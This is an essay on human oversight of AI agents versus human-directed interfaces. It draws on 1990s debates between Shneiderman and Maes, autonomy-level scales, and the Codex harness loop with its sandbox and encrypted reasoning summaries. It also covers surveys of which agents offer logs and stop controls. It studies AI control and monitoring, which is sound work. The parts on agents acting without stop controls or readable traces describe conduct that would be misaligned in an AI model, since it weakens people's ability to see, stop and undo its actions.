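# Human-Directed AI Interfaces and Autonomous Agents: The Personal-Computer Analogy and the Question of Oversight

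## Two ways to build an AI system, and what oversight requires

AI software for office work, research or programming comes in two broad designs. In a human-directed interface, a person sees the work as it happens and steers it throughout. An agent receives a goal, then chooses and carries out many steps towards it by itself. Designers disagree about which should be the normal way to use AI. Much of the disagreement is about human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to see, understand, stop and undo what a system does.

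Suppose a small firm keeps 2,000 customer records in one table. Phone numbers appear in five formats, and several hundred customers appear twice. In the human-directed version, the office manager opens the table and sees proposed corrections beside the rows. She accepts a new phone format for the whole column with one click. The system also proposes merging "J. Smith, 14 Mill Lane" with "John Smith, 14 Mill Lane". She rejects the merge because she knows they are a father and son with separate accounts, then scrolls back and reverses a similar merge she accepted a minute earlier. In the agent version, she types a request to tidy the table and remove duplicates, then goes to lunch. The agent merges the two Smiths into one customer while she is away, and when she returns, it reports that it has corrected 1,300 phone numbers and merged 300 pairs of records.

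The first version has a cost too. At ten seconds per merge, 300 proposals take her 50 minutes.

Advocates of human direction argue that AI should give people the kind of control that the graphical interface gave them over the personal computer. That interface let ordinary people command a complicated machine because they acted on visible objects and saw each result at once. A person who steers an AI system throughout a task supplies knowledge that the instructions left out, such as the fact that the Smiths are two people, and catches errors while they are small. An agent that returns only a result leaves her to judge finished work without having seen how it was done.

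Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a current statement of this view, describes the usual channel between people and AI as "a small text box and a long wait". The company, which develops AI models, concedes that chess and mathematics need no human participation, because the goal is fixed and no relevant knowledge is hidden. It also accepts that a machine should do alone whatever it does reliably alone. Phone formats probably belong in that category, but the Smiths don't.

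Supporters of agents reply that people want the work done, and that watching every step uses up much of the time the agent saves. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads core product development at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that ChatGPT Work can carry out whole, very complex tasks autonomously (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI створює агентів штучного інтелекту вже для будь-чого*). His colleague Andrew Ambrosino has given the desktop app control of his mailbox, Slack account and phone. He admits that it might copy something from a private message into a document, but he accepts the risk. Human involvement can also do harm. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) note in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that when material is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

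### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop run by the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same loop would work for the customer table.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (one of which runs commands on the computer), permission rules, a description of the working folder and, last, the manager's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run something, such as a command that lists all rows with matching addresses. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model may then request a merge, and the harness adds the result to the prompt as well.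 The loop ends and control returns to the person only when the model produces a message without a tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Codex's permissions are partly written into its prompt, which describes the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run), lists the folders the agent may write to, and specifies when it must ask the user before running a command. The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. For example, the sandbox does not protect the firm's table if it is in an online database that the agent reaches through another company's connector.

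The loop also leaves a record, since every call and result is added to the prompt, but a human cannot read all of it. The model's reasoning is returned as a readable summary, with the rest encrypted. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted digest of the earlier work.

This mechanism allows either design. If the harness paused after every proposed merge and showed it to the manager, the same model would be running in a human-directed interface.

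OpenAI's own figures show that agents' abilities in late 2026 are uneven. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Companies now also sell agents that don't wait for a request. OpenAI launched an "always-on" agent system called Dots in September (International Business Times, *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'*, 2026). In October, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet, which chooses which tasks deserve attention and, the company acknowledges, sometimes chooses wrongly (International Business Times, *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta*, 2026).

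### Seeing, understanding, stopping, undoing

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) lists "oversight, intervention, and recovery" among the working properties of an agent, because users need to supervise and correct it while it runs. Splitting this into four abilities is useful because a product can offer one and lack another.

The manager at her table sees each proposed merge before it takes effect, with both original rows beside it. How much she would see of an agent's work depends on the product. Manus, a general-purpose agent, shows a live view of the computer it operates and a detailed log with links to intermediate states. OpenAI's Operator placed a smaller preview inside the chat. Others show much less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of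 their actions with visible reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed traces. For many of the agents sold to businesses, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

A log can be visible and accurate without helping its reader spot mistakes. From a line recording that rows 418 and 1,207 are now one row, the manager can't tell whether the agent has merged a father with his son. In the interface she compares two rows while she is thinking about them, but after the agent's run she faces 300 such lines at once. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who were new to agents work with Manus and Operator, and found that an overwhelming amount of communication was one of five barriers. The manager can also miss mistakes in the interface. When she accepts one rule for 1,300 phone numbers, she understands the rule but may not realize that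 it garbles a dozen foreign numbers.

The interface merges nothing until someone accepts the change, so stopping it takes no effort. To stop the agent, she has to notice the problem and press a button in time, but the agent's appeal was that she could leave it unattended. Staufer and colleagues found a documented pause or stop control for 20 of their 30 agents. They found none for four agents that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). They relied on public documents and developers' replies and did not test the products, so some of the four may have a control that the documentation omits. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

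Whether the manager can undo a mistake depends less on the design than on where the work happens. If the agent edits a copy of the table, she can restore the original in one step, so its work is about as easy to reverse as work done through the interface. If the merges go straight into the billing system and the son receives his father's invoice, she can't recall it under either design. The interface still has a smaller advantage, because she knows which merge to reverse and can reverse it alone. After the agent's run, she may have to choose between searching for the bad merge and restoring the whole table, which would also undo the good phone number changes.

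In this example, the interface provides the first three abilities because the person takes part in the work, while an agent needs added tools for them, such as logs, stop controls and working copies. The interface keeps this advantage only while the person pays attention, and clicking accept 300 times in a row may cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention from approving many requests.

### Autonomy as a scale

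Most products fall somewhere between the two versions of the cleaning job, and engineers have long described the ground between them as a ladder. The best-known one comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the form that later researchers made standard, its ten levels are roughly these:

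1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer presents all the options.
3. It cuts them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation once the person approves.
6. It acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, then always reports.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to report.
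10. It decides and acts on everything without regard to the person.

The manager's table is at levels 4 and 5, and the agent that reports after lunch is at level 7. Data analysis tools have mostly stayed in this lower range. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers systems in which either the person or the system may take the next step, and finds only five of the ten levels in use. At the highest of these five, the system acts and then informs the person. One tool in the review, which closely resembles the manager's table, proposes merging or splitting groups of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user accepts.

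These levels describe who makes a single decision. Agents also plan, so Feng and colleagues classify them by the user's remaining role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement, and treat it as separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

| Level | User's role | The customer-records job at this level |
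|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The manager plans and works through the table; the system helps when she asks, and its suggestions wait for her approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work under a shared plan; she can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks whether relatives at one address count as one customer; she can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take the controls |
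| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only for a password, an obstacle it cannot get past, or a consequential action such as deletion |
| L5 | Observer | She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and L4 for jobs with many minor decisions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except perhaps in closed environments. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can write only to a copy of the customer table could run at L5 and do little damage. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five levels to rate agents that companies build for themselves, and requires stricter governance as the level rises.

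A single product often spans several levels on this scale. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat with an assistant at L1 and its "deep research" mode at L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before a purchase, ranges from L2 to L4. Perplexity's Comet browser, which acts on its own once it has a request, is at L4 to L5. HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, is at L1 to L3 while someone sets up an agent and at L5 once events in the database trigger the agent. Some products let users choose the level with what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls an autonomy slider. One example in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) is the code editor Cursor, which ranges from completing the programmer's text to a full agent mode. Karpathy favours the middle of the range for now, because a product has to work every time, not just once as in a demonstration.

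*Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while the Index assigns L5 to several products on the market. The two probably measure different things, since an L5 rating in the Index means that the user cannot intervene in a running task, not that the agent can operate without people in general. Feng and colleagues also blur the distinction between an agent's design and its capability. They propose to measure autonomy by the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, and on that test a more capable model would score higher even if the design stayed the same. The approver doesn't have to be human, either. *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, an engineer's guide to coding agents, describes a Codex feature that passes final approvals to a second agent.

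Shneiderman (2020), who coined the term direct manipulation for interfaces in which users act on visible objects through quick, reversible actions, argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He plots the two on separate axes instead. A camera is highly automated, but its owner still feels that she is operating it, while an airbag has to act too fast for anyone to intervene. He cites data cleaning as one field where automation can support human control, and the manager's one-click correction of a whole column fits that description. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether such scales predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex systems. At most, a level describes the user's formal role. The rating is L4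 whether the manager reads every request or just clicks through them.

### What the evidence could settle

The most direct test would give the same people the same model and the same 2,000 records in both versions, plant errors like the Smith merge, and count how many each person notices, stops and reverses. Experiments on people who supervise automated systems come closest to this. They measure whether a person catches a fault and takes over in time, though often with machines quite unlike a language-model agent. The history of computing can show that continuous direction once made a powerful machine usable by people without training, but not whether the same holds for a machine that makes its own plans. Theory can establish what follows from given assumptions about an agent's goals, but real products may not satisfy those assumptions. A working prototype proves that someone can build an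 interface for continuous direction, without proving that people oversee AI better with it. Performance comparisons can measure how much keeping a person in the work reduces performance, or show that it improves the result. Records of agents in use can show whether people read the logs and press the stop buttons they already have, but people choose which tasks to hand over, so a low rate of trouble may reflect the tasks as much as the design.

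## The historical record: personal computing and the 1990s dispute over software agents

Computer users have moved once before from handing over a whole job to steering the machine while it worked. In the 1950s most relied on batch processing: they prepared a complete program, gave it to an operator and collected a printout hours or days later. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander would formulate his problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then print 20 feet of numbers. The battle would be over before he received these results, which would give him only a tactic to test by simulation.

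A batch job resembles a task given to an agent in that the person waits and then receives a result. But the programmer had to specify every step of a batch job in advance, and the machine halted when it met a case the programmer had not foreseen. Users could not see the work as it ran, and they still had to do all the planning.

Licklider, a psychologist, had kept a log of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, mostly by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He had studied only himself and hoped he was not typical, but the log led him to propose a division of labour close to the one that advocates of human direction want now. People would set the goals, form hypotheses,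 judge the results and step in when something very unlikely happened. The computer would do the routine work between their decisions.

Other parts of the paper fit the case for agents better. Licklider noticed that people give each other goals but give computers "courses", or exact sequences of steps, and he wanted computers that could accept goals too. He thought close partnership was unnecessary for problems the user could think through in advance. He also expected the partnership to be temporary, though it could last ten years or 500, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work.

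### From time-sharing to the graphical interface

A computer cost several million dollars, too much to leave idle while one person thought. Engineers therefore developed time-sharing, in which the machine ran each user's job for a couple of seconds before moving to the next. Alan Kay, whose group at the research centre Xerox PARC later developed much of the graphical interface, describes the effect in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Alan Kay, 1990* (1990). Work that had required "enormous planning" became incremental, since a programmer could make a small change, find it was wrong and try another. John McCarthy of MIT helped originate both interactive computing and the software agent. He wrote memos urging time-sharing and also proposed an "advice taker", a program that would find things for its user in a huge network of information.

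Ivan Sutherland's 1962 drawing program, Sketchpad, combined the two ideas in a small way. A user sketched rough lines on a display and told the program to make all the angles right angles. Sketchpad worked out the steps itself, but she saw the drawing straighten at once.

Douglas Engelbart began his programme to augment human intellect in the same year. In 1968 his group showed about 3,000 people in San Francisco a system with a mouse, linked documents and a screen shared live with a colleague in Menlo Park. Kay was in the audience and admired it enormously, but he remembers that its users were all computer experts, willing to memorise hundreds of commands. He compares the system to a violin, on which someone who trained for long enough could play incredible music. Engelbart's system gave a few people very fine control of a computer, but most others would never learn to use it.

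Kay had made a similar mistake. His FLEX machine of the late 1960s had multiple windows, a pointing device and something like icons, but its interface repelled its intended users. Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, traces the remedy to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people think in separate ways through action, images and symbols. At PARC, the mouse provided for action, icons and windows for images, and the programming language Smalltalk for symbols. The group needed about five years and experiments with hundreds of users to turn this theory into a practical design.

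One of their smaller problems shows what they were after. Text editors of the time had an insert mode and a replace mode, so the same keystroke could add a letter or destroy one, and the writer had to remember which mode she was in. Kay let the selection shrink to nothing between two characters, and made typing always replace whatever was selected. If the selection is empty, the new letter simply goes in. The writer can see the selection, so she can see what her next keystroke will do. (Kay came in crowing about this and discovered that his colleague Larry Tesler already had it working.)

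Xerox sold an office computer with this kind of interface from 1981, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984. According to a critique of the Macintosh that byfield (1998) reposted to a mailing list, the guidelines for Windows and two rival systems, Motif and OPEN LOOK, list very similar principles. By then almost everyone who bought a personal computer got a version of the design.

### How direct manipulation gives control

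Shneiderman's term "direct manipulation" dates from 1982 and describes what the successful systems had in common. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, a paper from 1997, gives it three principles:

1. The objects and actions of interest stay continuously visible.
2. The user points, or presses labelled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
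3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effect on the object shows immediately.

His laboratory's FilmFinder follows all three. He demonstrates it in Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), the transcript of a public debate. FilmFinder shows 1,500 films as coloured dots, with the year along one axis and popularity up the other. As the user drags a slider for running time, the longer films vanish. When fewer than 25 dots remain, their titles appear.

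She can see which films there are and how she can filter them, because the films and the sliders are both on the screen. The display updates within a tenth of a second, so she knows which movement removed which films. If the update came a minute later, after she had moved four sliders, she would have to guess. Each step is small, so a wrong one does little harm, and she can stop the process just by not moving her hand. Dragging the slider back restores the films, which lets her try a setting without first working out whether it is a good one.

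The pointing and the labelled controls also help the interface feel direct. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, attribute part of this feeling to a short distance between what a person intends and what the machine offers. Someone who wants a recent film under two hours long, for example, finds controls for release date and running time.

Shneiderman also thought that people looking at a good display would notice things nobody had told a program to look for. He plotted the ages of 4,700 young offenders against the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Many had waited far longer than the 25-day limit. The plot also showed odd lines, which his team took for a bug. When they clicked on the dots, they found a series of drug arrests from one day in one county, all processed together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to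 anticipate such a pattern, which was a fair argument when programs searched only for what their programmers had specified.

Direct manipulation is poor at repetition because the user performs each action herself. Shneiderman called it embarrassing that, after 15 years, graphical interfaces still had no graphical macros (recorded sequences of actions that a user can replay). He wanted tools that would let people halt and resume an automatic run and undo damage they had not anticipated. He also wanted people to specify the repetition themselves, because he distrusted programs that guessed. One such program, Allen Cypher's EAGER, watched a person work. When it recognised two similar sequences, it showed a small smiling cat and offered to do the rest. It did well on two tasks in a test with seven people, but the approach proved hard to extend.

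### The objections to agents

Kay did not object to agents in principle. His 1989 essay looks forward to programs that act "as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis", and he calls the romance of management "nothing less than the creation of civilization itself". The blog post *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* summarises a passage of the essay in which he distinguishes two ways people have extended themselves, by manipulating tools and by managing other people, whom they persuade to work towards a goal. A person using a tool wants to know how efficiently she can handle it, while a person using an agent mainly wants to know how far she can trust it. The agent therefore has to explain itself well enough to convince her that it is working for her and is not an "escaped genie". Kay predicted that agents would spread quickly where mistakes matter little and are easy to undo, and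 slowly where mistakes are hard or impossible to undo.

Twelve years earlier, in the 1977 *Scientific American* article that predicted notebook-sized computers for the 1980s, Kay had also advised people to automate the materials of their work but not the work itself. He suggested that someone who likes to draw should program a new set of paints. The advice is persuasive for drawing, but it doesn't cover work that nobody enjoys.

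Mark Weiser, who started PARC's research on ubiquitous computing (computers spread through ordinary rooms and objects), disliked agents for a different reason. In *Open House* (Weiser, 1996), he recalls arguing about them with Nicholas Negroponte in front of 700 people at MIT, where an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and was fun up to a point, but also distracting. In *The World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993), he argues that "a good tool is an invisible tool". A blind man with a cane, for example, feels the street, not the cane. A computer that its owner must talk to, command or have a relationship with draws attention to itself, and even two people need a lot of time to learn to work together smoothly. OSnews reprinted the passage in 2025, presenting it as a takedown of current AI tools.

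The essay is less useful to advocates of human direction than it looks. Weiser criticizes both the butler and the graphical desktop for demanding attention, and a manager who checks a screen of proposed merges also gives the computer plenty of attention. He did not object to automation, either. The slides for his talk *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* describe a retrieval system that tracks things by badge and video as "just indexing, no 'agent'". A system that needs no attention can also leave people with no control. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Erickson describes an Apple building where the lights switched off automatically outside working hours. One Saturday evening they went off while a man and his six-year-old daughter were inside.

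Shneiderman's objection concerned control from the start. In *IEEE Software* in January 1993, he called for interfaces that let users predict the result of each action, repeat a sequence that worked, and recover easily from errors. He argued that users of an "intelligent" machine often don't know what it will do next. He cited usability studies at Maryland which found that people want a sense of mastery and accomplishment, but he gave no figures. He also pointed to commercial failures, including talking cars and Lotus HAL, a program that took spreadsheet commands in English.

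He worried most about responsibility. If designers persuade people that computers are intelligent, he argued, people will feel less responsible for failures. He collected headlines such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which seem to absolve the operators. But journalists were writing those headlines about ordinary software, so people evidently blamed the machine even when no agents were involved.

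His 1997 paper also criticizes the agents of the day on grounds more directly related to oversight. Their designs rarely let users monitor an agent's performance and gave them little information about how the program had modeled them. When an adaptive program makes a surprising change, the user has to stop and find out what happened, and may not know how to restore the previous state.

### Maes's case for delegation

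Pattie Maes debated Shneiderman at two conferences in early 1997. She ran the software agents group at the MIT Media Lab and had co-founded a company, Firefly, based on the group's work. By "agent" she meant software that has information about a user's habits and interests, acts without being told to, keeps running while the user does other things, and adapts as those interests change. Few of her examples would count as agents today, because most only made suggestions. Letizia looked ahead through the links on a web page and pointed out those likely to interest the reader. When a message arrived, the Remembrance Agent brought up earlier ones from the same sender. Kasbah went further by trading for its user. A student could tell it to sell a U2 album, ask $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out for most of two months, and it would negotiate with other people's agents.

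Maes's main argument was that the conditions that had made direct manipulation work were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, she said, a computer typically had one user and held a limited amount, and nothing on it moved or changed unless that user moved or changed it. A screen full of objects suited those conditions well. The web had no such limit and no overall structure, and it changed continuously without its readers' involvement. Maes didn't believe that anyone could draw a useful picture of it. Its new users were also untrained. They could not program their video recorders, and she did not expect them to cope with an interface designed for professionals.

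The number of things people had to keep track of was also growing. She pointed out that in other kinds of work, overloaded people eventually delegate, even when they could do each task themselves: "There is no other solution than to delegate." This argument applies whenever people have more to do than they have attention for, even if agents are no better than people at any of the tasks, because a better display doesn't give people more time.

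She added that some people don't want to do certain tasks, however good the tools are. She wouldn't repair her car's engine even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. She tells the mechanic what she wants, gives up control of the details, and accepts that she will never learn about engines because she would rather learn about something else. Her example answers Kay's advice about drawing, at least for people who don't want to be mechanics. But it relies on safeguards her software lacked, since mechanics have training and a reputation to lose, and the owner can tell whether the car starts.

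Shneiderman and Maes differed partly because they had different users in mind, as Maes said. He worked on well-organised data for professionals, while she worked on the web for people who used it a few hours a week. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she had kept to applications where an error, such as a wrong web page, did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman answered that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

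### What they agreed on

CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, advertised it as a contest in which Shneiderman's side would argue that people want "control and a sense of accomplishment". On stage, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on a good deal. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, because an agent can't predict every film a user might like, and users still need a good way to search for films themselves. She suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight the promising areas of the display. She closed with a slide saying that users must understand what an agent does and have control whenever they want it, and Shneiderman told the audience he could have written the slide himself.

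Neither Maes nor Shneiderman wanted agents to appear as cartoon butlers. Maes had predicted in *Intelligent Software* that agents would appear on the screen as "living" entities with facial expressions, but by 1997 she said that the most successful agents were practically invisible. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He accepted that programs could adapt "below the table", as a car's engine adjusts to the temperature, provided that users could still predict the results of their actions, as a driver can when turning the key.

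Firefly, which recommended music and films based on other users' tastes, shows how much of the dispute was about words. Shneiderman had searched its website for agents and found only a pleasant page of things to click. Maes replied that the site did have an agent, which monitored preferences and made recommendations. Both descriptions were accurate, since he was describing the interface and she was describing the software behind it.

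Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about responsibility. In 1995 Maes told WIRED that people would question who was responsible when an agent bought something its owner didn't want, as Rogers recalls in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* In the debate Maes said that owners should take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents rather than software in general. Shneiderman wanted designers to do more, and complained that a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics. Agent builders did know about the supervision problem. *Issues for future agent interface scenarios*, a Media Lab slide, includes the question "How can we tell what the agent is doing?" A companion slide, *Some people don't want agents*, mentions the fear that relying on an agent less smart than a human will be dangerous,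 and proposes building them anyway and seeing what happens.

Neither speaker offered an experiment comparing an agent with a direct manipulation interface on the same task. Shneiderman's laboratory had found that people located information faster with its sliders than by typing questions in English, but a question-answering program is not an agent. He ended by pleading with the audience to run such studies. In *Agents vs. direct manipulation*, Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues (1999) continued the argument at a web conference, with Shneiderman again on the panel.

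### What became of the agents

Agents with faces did badly. Apple's 1987 concept film, Knowledge Navigator, showed a bow-tied assistant who spoke with a professor and helped with his daily work. *Agents* notes that this assistant "only existed on video tape". Microsoft Bob, which surrounded the user with cartoon characters, had failed by the time of the debate. Microsoft then put an animated paperclip, the Office Assistant, into Office 97. It guessed what people were doing and interrupted to offer help, often with something they already knew how to do. By 1999 a Microsoft researcher, Eric Horvitz, had published a decision rule for when a program should act, ask or do nothing, but the company switched the Office Assistant off by default in 2001 and later removed it.

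These products provide little evidence about delegation. The paperclip took over hardly any work, and its users objected to its bad guesses and constant interruptions, as Weiser and Shneiderman would have predicted. Maes had given up on characters before the paperclip went on sale.

Software that made decisions for users without appearing as a character spread very widely. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed it a year later, but shops and media services adopted its method, collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what people with similar tastes have liked. Search engines ranked web pages, and mail services learned to recognise spam and hide it. Users mostly let companies' software filter their mail and decide which documents to retrieve and in what order, although Shneiderman had predicted in 1993 that they would soon specify these things for themselves.

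People kept some control over these systems, though how much depended on the product. A spam filter usually puts rejected messages in a folder, where the owner can find one and move it back, although she rarely learns why it was rejected. A search engine gives its user less control. It displays its results, but she can't see how it weighed them or which good page it placed four hundredth, and she can't change the weights. These programs also differ from what Shneiderman meant by an engine under the bonnet, because a ranking program determines what its user sees, while an engine controller doesn't affect the driver's view of the road. His half a point turned out to cover a large share of what people do with computers.

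Their spread fits Kay's forecast and Maes's choice of problems. There was far too much mail and web content for anyone to sort by hand, and a single mistake usually did little harm. But a filter can hide a job offer, and the person who loses one that way may never find out. So the popularity of these systems is weak evidence that people were overseeing them well.

### Why the graphical interface won

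The best evidence for the power of interface design comes from comparing the FLEX machine with the PARC systems that followed. FLEX already had windows, a pointing device and good graphics, yet people still could not use it comfortably. Better hardware helped the PARC systems, but Kay credits the improvement mainly to a better understanding of how users thought. Likewise, no one doubted the power of Engelbart's system, but its commands kept most people from using it. These cases suggest that who can control a powerful machine depends heavily on its interface.

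The commercial outcome is harder to interpret. Millions of people bought IBM-compatible personal computers in the 1980s and ran them by typing commands, so cheap chips and useful programs account for some of the success that people now attribute to the graphical interface. When that interface took over, it replaced typed commands and never had to compete with software that could carry out an afternoon's office work from one sentence. Shneiderman had good reason to count natural language among the failed technologies in 1997, but people now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences every day.

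Direct manipulation also solved a somewhat different control problem from the one that capable AI systems pose. A word processor does roughly what its user tells it, so the mistakes she sees and reverses are mostly her own. With a capable AI system, she must also catch mistakes in the system's decisions, some of them on matters she hadn't considered. Visible objects and a good undo command probably help with that too, but the adoption of the Macintosh didn't test this. The debaters couldn't have tested it in 1997 either, because the most autonomous system either of them described, Kasbah, had been tried with 200 people in a market for second-hand books and CDs.

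## The argument as made today, and how far the analogy holds

The best-known comparison between today's AI and early computing comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later directed AI at Tesla. In June 2025 he told an audience of mostly students that language models resemble the computers of the 1960s.

In CEOInterviews' transcript *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy works through the analogy part by part. The model corresponds to the processor, and its context window (the text it can take into account at once) corresponds to the memory. Computation is expensive, so it stays in central data centres, and people share the machines' time over a network. Typing to ChatGPT feels to him like using an operating system through a terminal. Some applications have graphical interfaces, but nobody has invented one that works for every task. Personal computing hasn't arrived because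 it doesn't yet make economic sense, but he sees an early sign of it in the Mac Mini, which suits some models well.

AI therefore lacks both a graphical interface and a machine that the user owns, and Karpathy's advice dealt mostly with the interface. He said that when people work with a model, the model generates and the person verifies, and the person is slower. A graphical interface speeds up the checking because people take in a picture with less effort than text. Cursor, for example, shows a proposed change to a program as red and green lines, and the programmer accepts or rejects it with one keystroke. Karpathy also advised limiting the model to small changes, because a change of 10,000 lines is little use to him if he still has to find the bugs in it.

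Products other than Cursor also have an autonomy slider, which sets how much the AI can do on its own. Perplexity, an AI search service, offers a quick search, a longer one and "deep research", and lists sources that the user can open.

Karpathy also preferred the middle of the range because he had watched self-driving cars take much longer than he first expected. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a 30-minute drive that needed no human intervention, and he thought the technology was imminent. Twelve years later companies were still working on it, and people were still helping Waymo's cars remotely. He therefore expected a decade of agents rather than a single year. For the time being he wanted developers to build fewer robots and more things like Iron Man's suit, which strengthens the person inside it but can also fly by itself. But he wasn't opposed to agents, and he spent the last part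 of the talk urging developers to rewrite their documentation so that agents could use it.

### Karpathy's own use of agents

Four months later, Karpathy said in a podcast interview that agents "just don't work". Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog collects Karpathy's statements, points out that by "agents" Karpathy meant something like an employee or an intern. Karpathy found the coding agents of the day good at routine code, but said they kept misinterpreting nanochat, his small language-model project, because he had not written it in the usual ways.

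Karpathy then went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Ma (2026) reports in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that by March Karpathy had hardly typed a line of code since December.

Karpathy's advice on checking the models' code loosened as well. In January 2026 he wanted anyone with code that mattered to "watch them like a hawk", because the models made wrong assumptions, built on them and didn't ask for clarification. Later that year, at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent. The notes on that talk in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* also record his advice to stay "in the loop a little bit", since a model that can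 restructure 100,000 lines of code may still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as holding programmers responsible for their software "just as before".

This is consistent with the idea of a slider. Karpathy's advice in 2025 depended on how often models failed, and he moved his own slider up when they began to fail less often. His December review, reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), still listed a slider and a graphical interface among the things a good AI application provides. It also called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the first convincing demonstration of an agent.

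The graphical half of Karpathy's comparison has held up less well, at least in his own house. He used to manage his lights, heating, blinds, pool and security system through several apps, and now he sends WhatsApp messages to an agent named Dobby that runs them all. He has replaced a set of graphical interfaces with a text box, although he thought a graphical interface was what AI was missing. Using Dobby for the lights fits Kay's forecast that agents would spread first where mistakes matter little, because Karpathy can see at once whether they came on, but using it for the security system fits less well.

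### The argument from scattered knowledge

In its July 2026 essay, Thinking Machines criticizes the text box much as Karpathy does in his talk, but it doesn't mention the personal computer. Its argument starts from what people know. A chef inventing a dish or a shopkeeper rearranging a display relies on know-how that is hard for outsiders to understand, differs from one shop to the next, and changes with each day's trade. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because they can't collect such knowledge, and that more intelligence wouldn't help them. The company thinks a single centralized AI would have the same problem, and concludes that AI has to work beside the people who hold the knowledge.

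It adds that people produce this knowledge by working, so a firm that took them out of the work would lose its source of that knowledge. Its example is Toyota, which put expert craftsmen back on its production lines in 2014. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the change, believed that people need to know a job before they can teach it to a machine.

Hayek's argument counts against a single planner for everybody, but not necessarily against agents. A shop could have its own agent, trained on its own records, that watches sales and occasionally asks the shopkeeper a question. Thinking Machines' tools for customizing models would help someone build one. Companies are also collecting records of how people work in order to train models on them, so some of the knowledge that is now hidden may soon be recorded. Thinking Machines answers that any such record is a snapshot of knowledge that keeps changing. That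 is more plausible for a chef than for someone who processes insurance forms, and the essay doesn't estimate how much work is like the chef's.

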